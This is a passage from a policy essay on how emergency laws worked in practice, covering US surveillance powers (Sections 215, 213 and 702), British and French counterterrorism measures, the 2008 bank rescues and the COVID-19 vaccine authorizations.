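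The sunset clause did not expose the bulk program, even though Congress had to renew Section 215 in 2006, 2010 and 2011. The clause did bring some oversight. One House member recalled in the Congressional Record that the Justice Department had left questions about its use of the Patriot Act unanswered, or called the answers classified, until the year the powers were due to expire. But a vote to renew a power is a weak check when members do not know what it does. Before the 2011 vote, the House Intelligence Committee did not give the rest of the House a document describing the program, according to a statement by Representative Justin Amash reproduced on the blog emptywheel.

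In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program to the public by leaking classified documents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read classified files, then examined about a dozen cases that officials had presented as successes. In January 2014 it reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The board also found, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

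Officials' best example was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 9/11 hijackers, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. They argued that a phone database would have revealed that he was in the United States. The board answered that the NSA was already intercepting the safe house's calls and the government could have traced them without everyone else's records. The two dissenting members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, objected that stopping plots was too narrow a test, because the records also helped investigators rule out suspects quickly. That benefit is real but modest for a database of nearly everyone's calls.

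In June 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. Under the new program, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain any within two steps of a suspect's number. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because phone companies had sent data it had no right to receive, and in early 2019 it shut the program down. The board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation.

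The Trump administration still asked Congress to make the power permanent. Section 215 lapsed on March 15, 2020, while the House and Senate were arguing over new privacy protections, and they never agreed on a renewal. The narrow rule on four kinds of business came back into effect, although the FBI can still use the broader power in investigations it began before the lapse. Bulk collection had lasted about 14 years, nearly 12 of them in secret, and had ended two years after the public found out about it.

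### Secret searches in drug cases

Section 213 lets police search a home or office with a warrant and tell the owner later. Congress gave it no expiration date. The Justice Department presented it as a way to avoid alerting terrorists.

In 2006, Congress required the federal courts to publish yearly figures on these searches. In the year to September 2013, investigators made 11,129 requests to delay notice of a search or to extend a delay. Of these, 9,401 were in drug cases and 51, or about 0.5%, were in terrorism cases.

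This is repurposing, judged by officials' argument for the law, but it is hard to call it abuse. The text never restricted the searches to terrorism, judges had already allowed some of them before 2001, and a judge must still approve each warrant. Police might well have obtained the same power through an ordinary crime bill, but they would have had to defend it as a tool for drug cases, and Congress could have decided whether to allow that.

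### Section 702 and the surveillance that outlived its law

Section 702 began as an attempt to give Bush's warrantless surveillance a legal basis. By the 2000s, American companies were carrying much of the world's email, so the NSA often needed an individual court order to read messages between two foreigners abroad. In August 2007 Congress took only days to pass a temporary fix that would expire after six months. It debated the permanent version for most of the following year and passed it in July 2008.

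Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted their procedures to the surveillance court each year. If the court approved, the government could order companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without going back to the court for each target. Officials estimated that the agencies had 89,138 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the later figure. The government also stores messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

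The oversight board that had dismissed the Section 215 phone records program judged Section 702 valuable. It found about 30 cases in which Section 702 had first identified unknown terrorists or plots. The best-known was that of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. While monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, the NSA found an email from Zazi asking for advice on explosives. Critics replied that investigators already knew the courier's email address and could have sought an individual order. Even so, this is much better evidence than anyone produced for Section 215.

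The searches for Americans' messages have a worse record. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had run improper searches on 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's killing and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The agencies also use Section 702 for much besides terrorism. After hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, officials used it to identify the group responsible and recover most of the ransom, according to CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. The law allowed this because it has always covered foreign intelligence in general, though politicians promoted it to the public mainly as protection against terrorism.

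Congress gave Section 702 a repeal date from the start (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025) and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for searches for information about Americans failed on a tie, 212 to 212. That year's renewal tightened the FBI's rules but widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that this second change vastly expanded the program's potential reach.

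Before the next deadline, in April 2026, members who wanted a warrant rule blocked a long renewal and agreed to only a ten-day extension, according to Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026). Section 702 expired on June 12, when a further extension ran out. Collection continued because the law lets existing court approvals run their full term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the court had reportedly given a one-year approval in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

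A week before the lapse, Senate committee chairmen Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to replace the expiring authority. Under such an order, the program would again rest on presidential power alone, as it did when it began in 2001.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the section. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the section. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were nonetheless pushing for early renewal. More than 25 civil society groups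 objected to adding the section to the bill without a proper debate and vote. Negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18.

The sunset clause has worked better for this program than it did for Section 215, because members of Congress knew what they were voting on. It has forced a serious debate over warrants, but it has not yet shown whether the country can manage without the program.

### Britain and France

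Britain passed its Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act in about a month in late 2001. The act let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if the government could not deport them, usually because they risked torture at home. The government held 16 men under this power, most of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

In December 2004 the judicial committee of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that detaining the foreign suspects breached human rights law. The law did not apply to British citizens, who could pose the same danger. It also let a foreign suspect go free if he left for any country that would take him, which made little sense if he was dangerous. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the men stayed in custody until the power expired in March 2005. Parliament replaced it with control orders, which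 imposed curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. These also covered British citizens, so a ruling against discrimination led to milder restrictions that could apply to more people. A weaker system replaced control orders in 2011.

Parliament did not always grant the powers the government requested. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Prime Minister Tony Blair asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days before charge instead of 14. The Commons rejected this and approved 28 days, a vote Vermeule cites as further evidence that emergencies can constrain governments. The limit returned to 14 days in 2011, so the ratchet effect did not hold in this case.

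On October 8, 2008, the Treasury used the 2001 Act to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that had just collapsed. About 300,000 British savers had money in its online accounts. To freeze the assets, the Treasury needed only reasonable grounds to believe that a foreign person or government was likely to harm the British economy. For a time its website listed the bank alongside al-Qaeda, and tens of thousands of Icelanders signed a petition declaring that they were not terrorists.

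Alistair Darling, the finance minister, said that Iceland had told him it would not honor its obligations to British savers. A transcript of the call, published later, records a less definite answer. The freeze was quick and kept the assets in Britain, but nobody can show that they would otherwise have left. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the order within 28 days, and the Treasury lifted it in June 2009, when the emergency was over. The power to make such orders remained, and in 2016 the Treasury used it against two Russians whom a public inquiry had found responsible for poisoning the former spy Alexander Litvinenko.

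France kept its emergency rules for longer than planned and then wrote versions of them into ordinary law. After gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on November 13, 2015, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law. It was supposed to last 12 days, but Parliament extended it repeatedly until November 2017. During the emergency, police could search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's approval.

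In the first months of the emergency, police carried out more than 3,000 searches, which led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. That count may understate the value of the searches, because they may also have disrupted plots or produced intelligence that never reached a court. The government also used its emergency powers against protesters. Within weeks it put 24 environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate summit, arguing that the police were too busy with terrorism to handle violent protests as well. Amnesty International later counted hundreds of orders that kept individuals away from demonstrations, most of them issued during protests against a new labor law. The emergency did not prevent the worst attack of the period, in Nice in July 2016, when a truck driver killed 86 people.

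As the emergency ended, Parliament moved several of its powers into ordinary law, including restrictions on suspects' movements, closures of places of worship and security zones. Under the new law, a judge must approve home searches, and officials can confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. Given these limits, Johnson's claim in *Permanent Emergency* that the emergency ended in form rather than substance is a little too strong. Parliament gave the new powers an expiry date, extended it once and made them permanent in 2021.

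### Did the laws close real gaps?

One very good argument for the Patriot Act is that it removed the legal basis for "the wall," rules that had kept the FBI's intelligence investigators apart from its criminal investigators. Few people now want those rules back. In August 2001, the bureau learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, was in the United States. A criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search for him, and headquarters refused because of the wall. The 9/11 Commission found that officials had misunderstood the rules and that the confusion had hampered the search.

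Even this gap may not have needed an emergency law. In 2002 a special appeals court held that the original 1978 surveillance statute had never required the wall, which suggests that the attorney general could have removed it with new instructions. Other parts of the Act let investigators do in terrorism cases what police could already do in criminal ones. Roving wiretaps, for example, follow a suspect who keeps changing phones, and Congress had allowed them in criminal investigations since 1986. Congress would probably have passed so modest a change through ordinary procedure. There was a better case for acting quickly than for passing a 342-page bill, since Congress could have made the simple repairs first and taken longer over the rest.

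Defenders of Section 702 rely mostly on the word of officials. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). This shows that officials use the program heavily, but not what they would lack without it. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) quotes, among other testimonials, President Trump's 2018 statement that the program had "unquestionably saved American lives". The absence of another attack on the scale of 9/11 proves little, because airlines also locked their cockpit doors and American forces destroyed al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan.

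Better evidence would come from reviewing the case file for each plot the authorities stopped, to see which legal power produced the first lead and whether an older power would have produced it in time. Peter Bergen and colleagues at the think tank New America tried this in 2014 with public records on 225 people accused of terrorism. They traced the start of at most 1.8% of the cases to the phone records program and 4.4% to Section 702, and found that informants, community tips and ordinary police work mattered far more. But public records may omit some of the agencies' successes.

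Changes in how agencies use a power can also help test whether they need it. The FBI reports that its searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although Goitein warns that the bureau does not track all of them. If the searches it stopped making were vital, officials should be able to show a reviewer with security clearance some cases that went wrong without them. The oversight board was well placed to do that review, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members.

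## Did the bank rescues of 2008 work, and what did the haste cost?

Congress could have spent longer on the security laws of 2001 at little risk. A bank run is a better reason for haste, because it can destroy a bank in days. Banks lend for years but let depositors withdraw at any time, and they keep only a little money on hand. When some depositors withdraw their money, the others have good reason to hurry, since the last in line may get nothing. As Posner and Vermeule explain, fear alone can therefore bring down a bank. The big American investment banks were even more exposed, because they relied on short-term loans from other firms and had to renew many of those loans every day. One of them, Bear Stearns, had about $18 billion in ready money on Monday, March 10, 2008, and about $2 billion by Thursday night.

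### From Bear Stearns to the $700 billion request

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued Bear Stearns that weekend without asking Congress. Section 13(3) of its founding law, added in 1932, let it lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if five members of its board agreed. According to the economics blog Money and Banking, the Fed had not lent directly to firms other than banks since the Great Depression. It lent about $29 billion against Bear Stearns's mortgage assets so that the bank JPMorgan Chase would buy the firm.

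In September the Fed used this power to rescue one failing firm but not another. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15 without a Fed loan. The next day the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for a stake of nearly 80%. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, later testified that saving Lehman would have meant breaking the law. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) contrasts this with the economist Laurence Ball's argument that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no right to demand the AIG shares, but an appeals court threw out the case because the shareholder who sued had no standing. Neither dispute produced a final ruling on the limits of the 1932 power.

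Lehman's collapse also caused losses at a money market fund, a type of fund that savers treat much like a bank account. Investors pulled out of similar funds, which then stopped buying the short-term debt that ordinary companies use to pay their bills. Swagel (2009), who was a senior Treasury official during the crisis, writes that this run led to the request to Congress. On September 19 the Treasury guaranteed the funds with money that Congress had set aside in 1934 to defend the dollar. Withdrawals soon slowed, and Congress later banned the Treasury from using the money that way again.

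On Saturday, September 20, the Treasury Department asked Congress for $700 billion in a proposal of about three pages, *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008). For two years, it would have let Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, buy mortgage-related assets on whatever terms he chose. His decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Nobody knew which banks held the worst mortgages, and Paulson hoped that buying them would restore trust in sound banks. Murphy and Webel analyzed the plan for Congress in *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008), using a draft that a news service had emailed to its subscribers.

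The Treasury had begun planning by February 2008, when Paulson asked his staff to work on options with the Fed. They set out four in a memo that became known as "Break the Glass", including buying shares in banks, according to Brookings (2018). Swagel explains that the Treasury lacked the legal authority for such measures and that Congress was reluctant to grant it. An early request might also have started the panic it was supposed to prevent. But the Treasury could have privately drafted a full bill, with rules for choosing banks, and kept it ready.

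### What thirteen days in Congress changed

Critics soon called the proposal a blank check. Party leaders rewrote it over nine days, but on September 29 the House rejected the new version by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 778 points, or about 7%. The Senate passed an amended bill on October 1. The House accepted it on October 3, and President Bush signed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act the same day. It created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which differed from the Treasury's draft in several ways:

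- The Treasury got $250 billion at once, another $100 billion if the president certified the need, and the last $350 billion unless Congress objected.
- A board of senior officials, a special inspector general, a panel appointed by Congress and the government's auditors would all watch the program.
- Courts could overturn arbitrary decisions, though in most cases they could not halt a purchase.
- Firms that took the money had to accept limits on executive pay and usually give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.
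- The Treasury could buy any financial instrument, not only mortgage assets, if this would help stabilize the financial system.

The useful changes came mostly from the nine days of bargaining before the House rejected the bill on September 29. The rejected bill already contained the installments, the oversight board and the inspector general, according to a summary by the House of Representatives (2008). In the four days after the vote, Congress mostly added tax breaks worth about $150 billion to win votes, and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000.

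The Act's broader authority to buy assets mattered most. Within two weeks of its passage, the Treasury decided to buy bank shares instead of mortgages, which its own draft would not have allowed. If Congress had passed that draft in a day, Paulson would have had to ask for another law during the panic. Calomiris and Khan (2015) point out in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* that the power to buy shares was almost an afterthought even in the final Act.

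Congress still wasted some of its time, since nine days was enough to hear from a few economists. Calomiris and Khan report that it invited no independent witnesses with other ideas to testify in those weeks, although many economists were willing. A senior congressional aide told one of them that Democrats expected to win the coming election and did not want testimony that might force them to take responsibility for a plan.

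It is hard to show that the delay did serious damage. Washington Mutual failed on September 25, and Wachovia, another large bank, needed a buyer a few days later, but regulators dealt with both under existing law. The Dow regained much of its loss the day after the House vote, then fell about 18% in the first full week after the Act passed, so the law alone did not calm investors. The Treasury paid out the first money on October 28. Meanwhile, the Fed's loans and the guarantee for money market funds had kept much of the financial system running, which gave Congress time to debate.

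### Where the money went

On October 13 Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to the Treasury and pressed them to accept a combined $125 billion, whether they needed it or not. By the end of 2009 the Treasury had bought shares in 707 institutions. It had announced in November 2008 that it would not buy mortgage assets, but in 2009 it put some money into partnerships with private investors who did. The Congressional Budget Office (2024), which makes financial estimates for Congress, gave these final figures.

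| Use of the money | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in banks | $205 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
| AIG | $68 billion | Cost of $15 billion |
| Carmakers and their lenders | $80 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
| Investment partnerships | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| Help for homeowners | $31 billion | Cost of $31 billion |
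| Total, with small programs | $444 billion | Cost of $31 billion |

The partnerships, the closest thing to the original plan, received about 4% of the total. The switch to bank shares still aimed to stop the panic, so it was not repurposing. But the $700 billion limit was less restrictive than members of Congress may have thought. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), one of the new watchdogs, noted that the Treasury had stretched the money well beyond the sum Congress had approved by working with the Fed.

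### Did the rescue stop the panic?

The panic eased. A common measure of fear among banks is the gap between the interest rate they charge each other and the rate on US government debt. After Lehman failed, this gap reached about 4.5 percentage points. Calomiris and Khan report that it fell by 4.3 points in the year after the Treasury announced the share purchases. The nine banks' share prices rose 34% between October 10 and October 14.

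Veronesi and Zingales (2010), in *Paulson's gift*, estimated that the rescue produced a net benefit of $86–109 billion. They calculated that the shares and debts of the largest banks gained about $130 billion in value around the announcement, after allowing for movements in the wider market, at a cost to taxpayers of $21–44 billion. They attribute the net benefit to a lower risk of bankruptcy, which they estimate would have destroyed 22% of a bank's value. The biggest winners were the bondholders of three former investment banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. JPMorgan Chase, which was healthier and could have gained from its rivals' troubles, lost value.

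Calomiris and Khan think this study understates the rescue's cost. Once the government had saved Citigroup and Bank of America, it was in effect committed to saving them again, and it gave each another $20 billion within about three months. Investors could partly foresee this, so the cost should include the value of that implied promise. It is also impossible to isolate the effect of the share purchases, because on the same day the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, guaranteed new bank debt, and the Fed announced details of a plan to buy companies' short-term debt. Both of these measures relied on existing laws.

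Some economists doubt that the danger was as great as Paulson claimed, since no major financial firm failed because of its direct dealings with Lehman. Others, including John Taylor of Stanford, argue that the confusing first plan frightened investors. But Taylor concedes that conditions began to improve once the government made clear that it would buy shares. Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*, reports that most academic economists probably think the rescues of critical firms were necessary, given the alternatives at the time. The whole package very likely stopped a run that was still under way in October, but it is uncertain how much of this was due to the rushed Act and how much to older powers.

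### Why a cash profit can hide a cost

The help to the banks was not free, even though the government made money on its bank shares and politicians have often said that the banks paid back every dollar. Suppose the government puts $100 into a shaky bank, with an 80% chance of getting back $105 and a 20% chance of getting back $40. On average it gets back $92, so it has given away at least $8. If the bank recovers, the accounts will still show a $5 profit. The true cost is higher than $8 because the bad outcome would come in a deep recession, when taxpayers could least afford it.

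The Treasury gave banks more generous terms than a private investor did. In September 2008 Warren Buffett's company invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs and received a 10% dividend, plus warrants for shares worth as much as its investment. The Treasury accepted 5% a year at first and warrants for shares worth 15% of its investment. At the end of 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the first $247 billion of TARP money included a subsidy of $64 billion, or about 26%.

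Lucas applied this reasoning to all the American rescues and put their cost at $498 billion, valued at about the time the government acted.

| Rescue | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $311 billion |
| TARP | $90 billion |
| Federal Housing Administration (mortgage insurance) | $60 billion |
| Federal Reserve lending | $21 billion |
| Deposit insurance and small business lending | $16 billion |

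The methods give very different results for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home loans. By 2014 the government had received $58 billion more from them in cash than it had put in. Lucas counts a loss of $311 billion, because in 2008 and 2009 nobody knew how far house prices would fall. That estimate may be too high, since market prices in a panic partly reflect fears that a successful rescue will remove. It also leaves out the benefit to the wider economy. But it is fairer than the cash total for judging a decision made in haste, because it is based on what officials could know at the time and doesn't depend on how lucky they were.

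### Favoritism and risk

The Treasury began handing out money before it had written clear rules on who should get it. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, traced the applications of 537 publicly traded banks and other financial firms. Firms with a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be approved than similar firms without one. Firms based in the district of a House member on a key finance committee had a 6.3-point advantage.

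Well-connected firms might differ from others in ways Duchin and Sosyura couldn't measure. To check, they looked at connections that should no longer have mattered, such as a director with a regulatory background who had left the firm before the crisis, and found that these had little effect. Connected firms also performed worse after they got the money, so their contacts probably hadn't just helped officials pick good investments. The study left out the largest banks, which took much of the money, so it shows favoritism in only part of the program.

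Government auditors found that about 12% of the approved cases they reviewed had clear warning signs, such as a poor rating from examiners. Of these 66 institutions, 39% later missed at least one dividend payment to the Treasury, compared with 20% of all participants. The Fed's inspector general concluded that formal procedures from the Treasury would have made the reviews consistent and complete. Officials could have written those procedures in the spring, when they were already considering share purchases.

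The rescue may also have encouraged banks to take more risk. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) compared banks that the government approved for rescue money with similar banks that it turned down, using records of nearly all US mortgage applications from 2006 to 2009. The approved banks did not lend more than the others, but they moved toward riskier mortgages, corporate loans and securities. Their capital, which absorbs losses, rose from 9.9% to 10.9% of assets, so they looked safer to regulators even as their shares became more volatile. Approved banks that never took the money behaved the same way. The most likely reason is that all the approved banks now expected the government to save them.

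Economists disagree about whether the rescues increased lending. Li (2013) also found that politics influenced which banks got the money, but calculated that the money significantly increased the supply of loans. Researchers have to guess how much each bank would have lent without help, and in a deep recession many would have cut lending sharply. The evidence that banks took more risk is more consistent, although it covers only the first year or so.

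### The carmakers

General Motors and Chrysler were close to running out of cash in late 2008. The House passed a bill to lend them $14 billion, but it failed in the Senate on December 11, when 52 members voted to proceed and 60 were needed. Eight days later Bush lent the two companies $17.4 billion from TARP. His lawyers relied on the Act's definition of a financial institution, which covers "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks and insurers. Bush was repurposing a fund that Congress had created to stabilize finance, for a use Congress had just failed to approve.

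Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, argue that the loans were still legitimate. They would accept an emergency measure that changes society rather than merely restoring it if it follows a severe crisis, is transparent and temporary, has broad political support, and does not discriminate against vulnerable groups. They concede serious doubts about whether Congress had authorized the loans, but Bush, President-elect Obama and the Democratic leaders of both chambers all supported them.

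The vote count supports their case, because majorities in both chambers had backed a rescue and only the Senate's 60-vote rule stopped it. However, most Senate Republicans were opposed, so the consensus was narrower than the leaders' approval implied. If party leaders' approval can replace a vote, the 60-vote rule offers no protection in an emergency. The Supreme Court never decided whether the loans were legal. It refused to block Chrysler's sale in June 2009, and the sale went through.

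The rescue achieved its aim. Econbrowser's *The bailouts of 2007-2009* quotes officials who worked on the rescue as saying that the companies got back on their feet and helped the economy recover. They were judging their own work, but both companies did survive. An ordinary bankruptcy might also have saved them if private lenders had been willing to finance it, but such lenders were very hard to find in the winter of 2008.

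### Ireland's overnight guarantee

On the evening of September 29, hours after the House vote, Irish ministers and officials met in Dublin because Anglo Irish Bank was about to run out of cash. By morning the government had guaranteed nearly all the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice the country's annual output. Ministers who were not at the meeting approved the guarantee by telephone. Parliament passed the necessary law within three days.

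The guarantee stopped the run at first. But the banks had made enormous loans to property developers who could not repay them, while officials believed the banks were only short of cash. The state eventually put about €64 billion into the banks, including some €35 billion into Anglo and a smaller lender, Irish Nationwide. It recovered part of this by selling shares in the surviving banks, and a decade later the state auditor estimated the net cost at roughly €40 billion. In November 2010 Ireland had to accept an emergency loan from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund.

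In an official report, *The Irish Banking Crisis* (2010), Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the central bank in 2009, accepted that the government needed to give some broad guarantee. He objected mainly that the guarantee it gave covered long-term bonds the banks had already sold. Holders of those bonds could not demand their money early, so covering them did nothing to stop the run, but it made it much harder to impose losses on them later. A second inquiry, *Misjudging Risk* (2011), led by the Finnish official Peter Nyberg, found that the authorities had acted on poor information about the banks' loans.

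The government would have spent most of the €64 billion even without the rush, because the banks had already made the bad loans and any government would have protected ordinary depositors. But the central bank could probably have kept Anglo open for a few days with emergency loans, as Honohan later argued. Ministers could have used that time to exclude existing bonds from the guarantee. Officials had also discussed a guarantee months before that night, so they could have worked out earlier which debts it needed to cover.

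### Britain's one-year law

Britain nationalized Bradford & Bingley that same Monday, September 29, under a law it already had. Parliament had rushed through the Banking (Special Provisions) Act in February to take over Northern Rock, but the Act's wording covered other banks too. The Treasury used the Act to take over Bradford & Bingley's mortgages and transfer its savings accounts to another bank. In October it used the Act again to move savings out of the British arms of two Icelandic banks, the same week it froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law.

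The power to take over banks expired after one year, which gave ministers a deadline for replacing it with a better law. They consulted banks, lawyers and the public several times during 2008, and the Banking Act 2009 came into force on February 21, 2009, just as the old power ran out. The Act lets the authorities sell a failing bank to a private buyer, move its business to a temporary bank run by the central bank, or nationalize it, and it sets out when they may do so. In March 2023, the Bank of England used the Act to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 over a weekend.

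The first law, the 2008 Act, left Northern Rock's shareholders with nothing because it required the official valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. The shareholders sued, but the courts upheld the rule. For everyone else, Britain's sequence worked better than Ireland's, because the rushed law dealt with the immediate danger and its expiry date made Parliament write a more careful one.

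### What became of the American powers

TARP ended. In 2010 Congress cut its limit from $700 billion to $475 billion, and the Treasury's authority to make new commitments expired that October. The last firm repaid its investment in September 2023.

Congress also narrowed the Fed's emergency lending powers in 2010, through the Dodd-Frank Act. The Fed can no longer use Section 13(3) to save a single failing firm. It must lend through a program open to many borrowers, get the Treasury secretary's approval and report to Congress within a week. Calomiris and Khan find the limits reasonable, but warn that they make it more important to plan for the next crisis. When a run on Silicon Valley Bank spread to other lenders in March 2023, the Fed followed the new rules by offering loans to banks in general.

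The government still controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In July 2008 Congress authorized a new regulator to take charge of the two companies if they got into trouble, and in September the regulator did so, through an arrangement called conservatorship. Paulson called this a "time out", but the law set no date for it to end. The Treasury's power to buy the companies' shares was due to expire on December 31, 2009. A week before then, the Treasury rewrote its contracts to cover unlimited losses for three more years, so the deadline stopped new deals but didn't limit the government's existing commitments.

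In 2012 the Treasury began taking almost all of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the companies' regulator had acted within its powers. The government conservatorship was still in place in early 2026, more than 17 years after it began. That January President Trump directed the companies to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to lower interest rates on home loans, a purpose unrelated to the panic of 2008. Members of Congress have proposed several replacements for the arrangement, but none has become law.

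## Which COVID-19 emergency rules worked, which lapsed and which were abused?

A virus, like a bank run, can spread faster than a legislature can debate a response. Many governments wasted the first weeks of 2020 and then took several kinds of shortcut at once. By spring, 54% of the world's democracies had declared a state of emergency, compared with 33% of autocracies, which, as Just Security points out, already had vast powers. Unlike earlier emergencies, the pandemic allows us to compare different rules, because many governments faced the same danger at the same time.

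### How the vaccine program saved time

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of its health and defense departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the departments had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

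Vaccine developers normally finish one stage and study the results before they pay for the next, because many candidates fail. The six companies in the program overlapped the stages instead.

| Stage | Usual practice | Under Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Finished before human trials | At least half the companies ran some of them during human trials, or relied on data from similar vaccines |
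| First human trials | A small group, to check safety and immune response | All six companies kept this step |
| Choice of dose | Find the smallest dose that works | One company skipped this and chose a dose with the greatest chance of working |
| Review before the final trial | About six months, by one company's account | Three weeks at the same company |
| Final trial | Starts after the earlier trials | Started before the first trial had ended |
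| Mass production | Starts after the trials succeed | Started during the trials |

The government mainly risked money, because the doses already made would have been worthless if a vaccine had failed its final trial. These trials were large, with about 44,000 people in the one run by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech and about 30,000 in Moderna's. Both vaccines were about 95% effective. The epidemic also shortened the trials, because researchers could compare the vaccine and placebo groups as soon as enough participants had caught the disease.

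Operation Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit, because Pfizer paid for its own research and took only an advance order from the program, worth nearly $2 billion. The first Americans outside the trials got their shots on December 14, 2020, ahead of the target, but production lagged, and the companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. The program did end. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the program's successor dissolved and handed its work to the health department.

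### The same legal standard for vaccines and malaria pills

The vaccines reached the public through emergency use authorization, a power that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2003. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's Emergency Use Authorization* (Casciotti, 2022) traces this power to two earlier failures. In the Gulf War of 1991, the military could give troops unapproved drugs only under rules written for medical research. After the anthrax letters of 2001, health officials offered postal workers a vaccine under the same rules, and few accepted, partly because the consent form made them feel like experimental subjects. Casciotti, a former Defense Department lawyer, worked on the legislation and is not a neutral judge of it, but Congress clearly wrote it years before the pandemic, when it had time to think about the terms.

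A company seeking full approval must submit full reports of studies showing that its product is safe and effective. The FDA can grant an emergency authorization on less evidence, if it finds it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate approved alternative.

The FDA demanded much more than this from the vaccine makers. It asked for a large final trial with clear and compelling results, and for at least half the participants to be followed for two months or more after their last dose. Two of its officials, Krause and Gruber, explained the two-month rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020). The White House held up the guidance that fall because the rule made it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the November election. The FDA published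 the rule anyway, in papers for its outside advisers.

According to Yale Medicine, full approval normally requires six months of follow-up and more data on manufacturing and plant inspections. The FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on December 11, 2020, and fully approved it on August 23, 2021 (Marks 2021, *EUA of Vaccines*).

Even six months of follow-up would almost certainly have missed the rare but dangerous clotting disorder linked to a third vaccine, made by Johnson & Johnson's Janssen unit. The FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022 after 60 confirmed cases of the disorder, nine of them fatal. Americans had received more than 18 million doses, so the rate was about three cases per million. At that rate, one would expect 0.07 cases among the roughly 22,000 people who received the vaccine in its main trial. Doctors found the problem because the government kept collecting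 reports after the vaccine's release.

The FDA had used the same power very differently in March 2020. On March 19, President Trump promoted two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, as possible cures. Nine days later, the agency authorized both for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mainly laboratory tests, a short Chinese report on 100 patients with an unspecified comparison group, and a non-randomized French survey of 20 patients.

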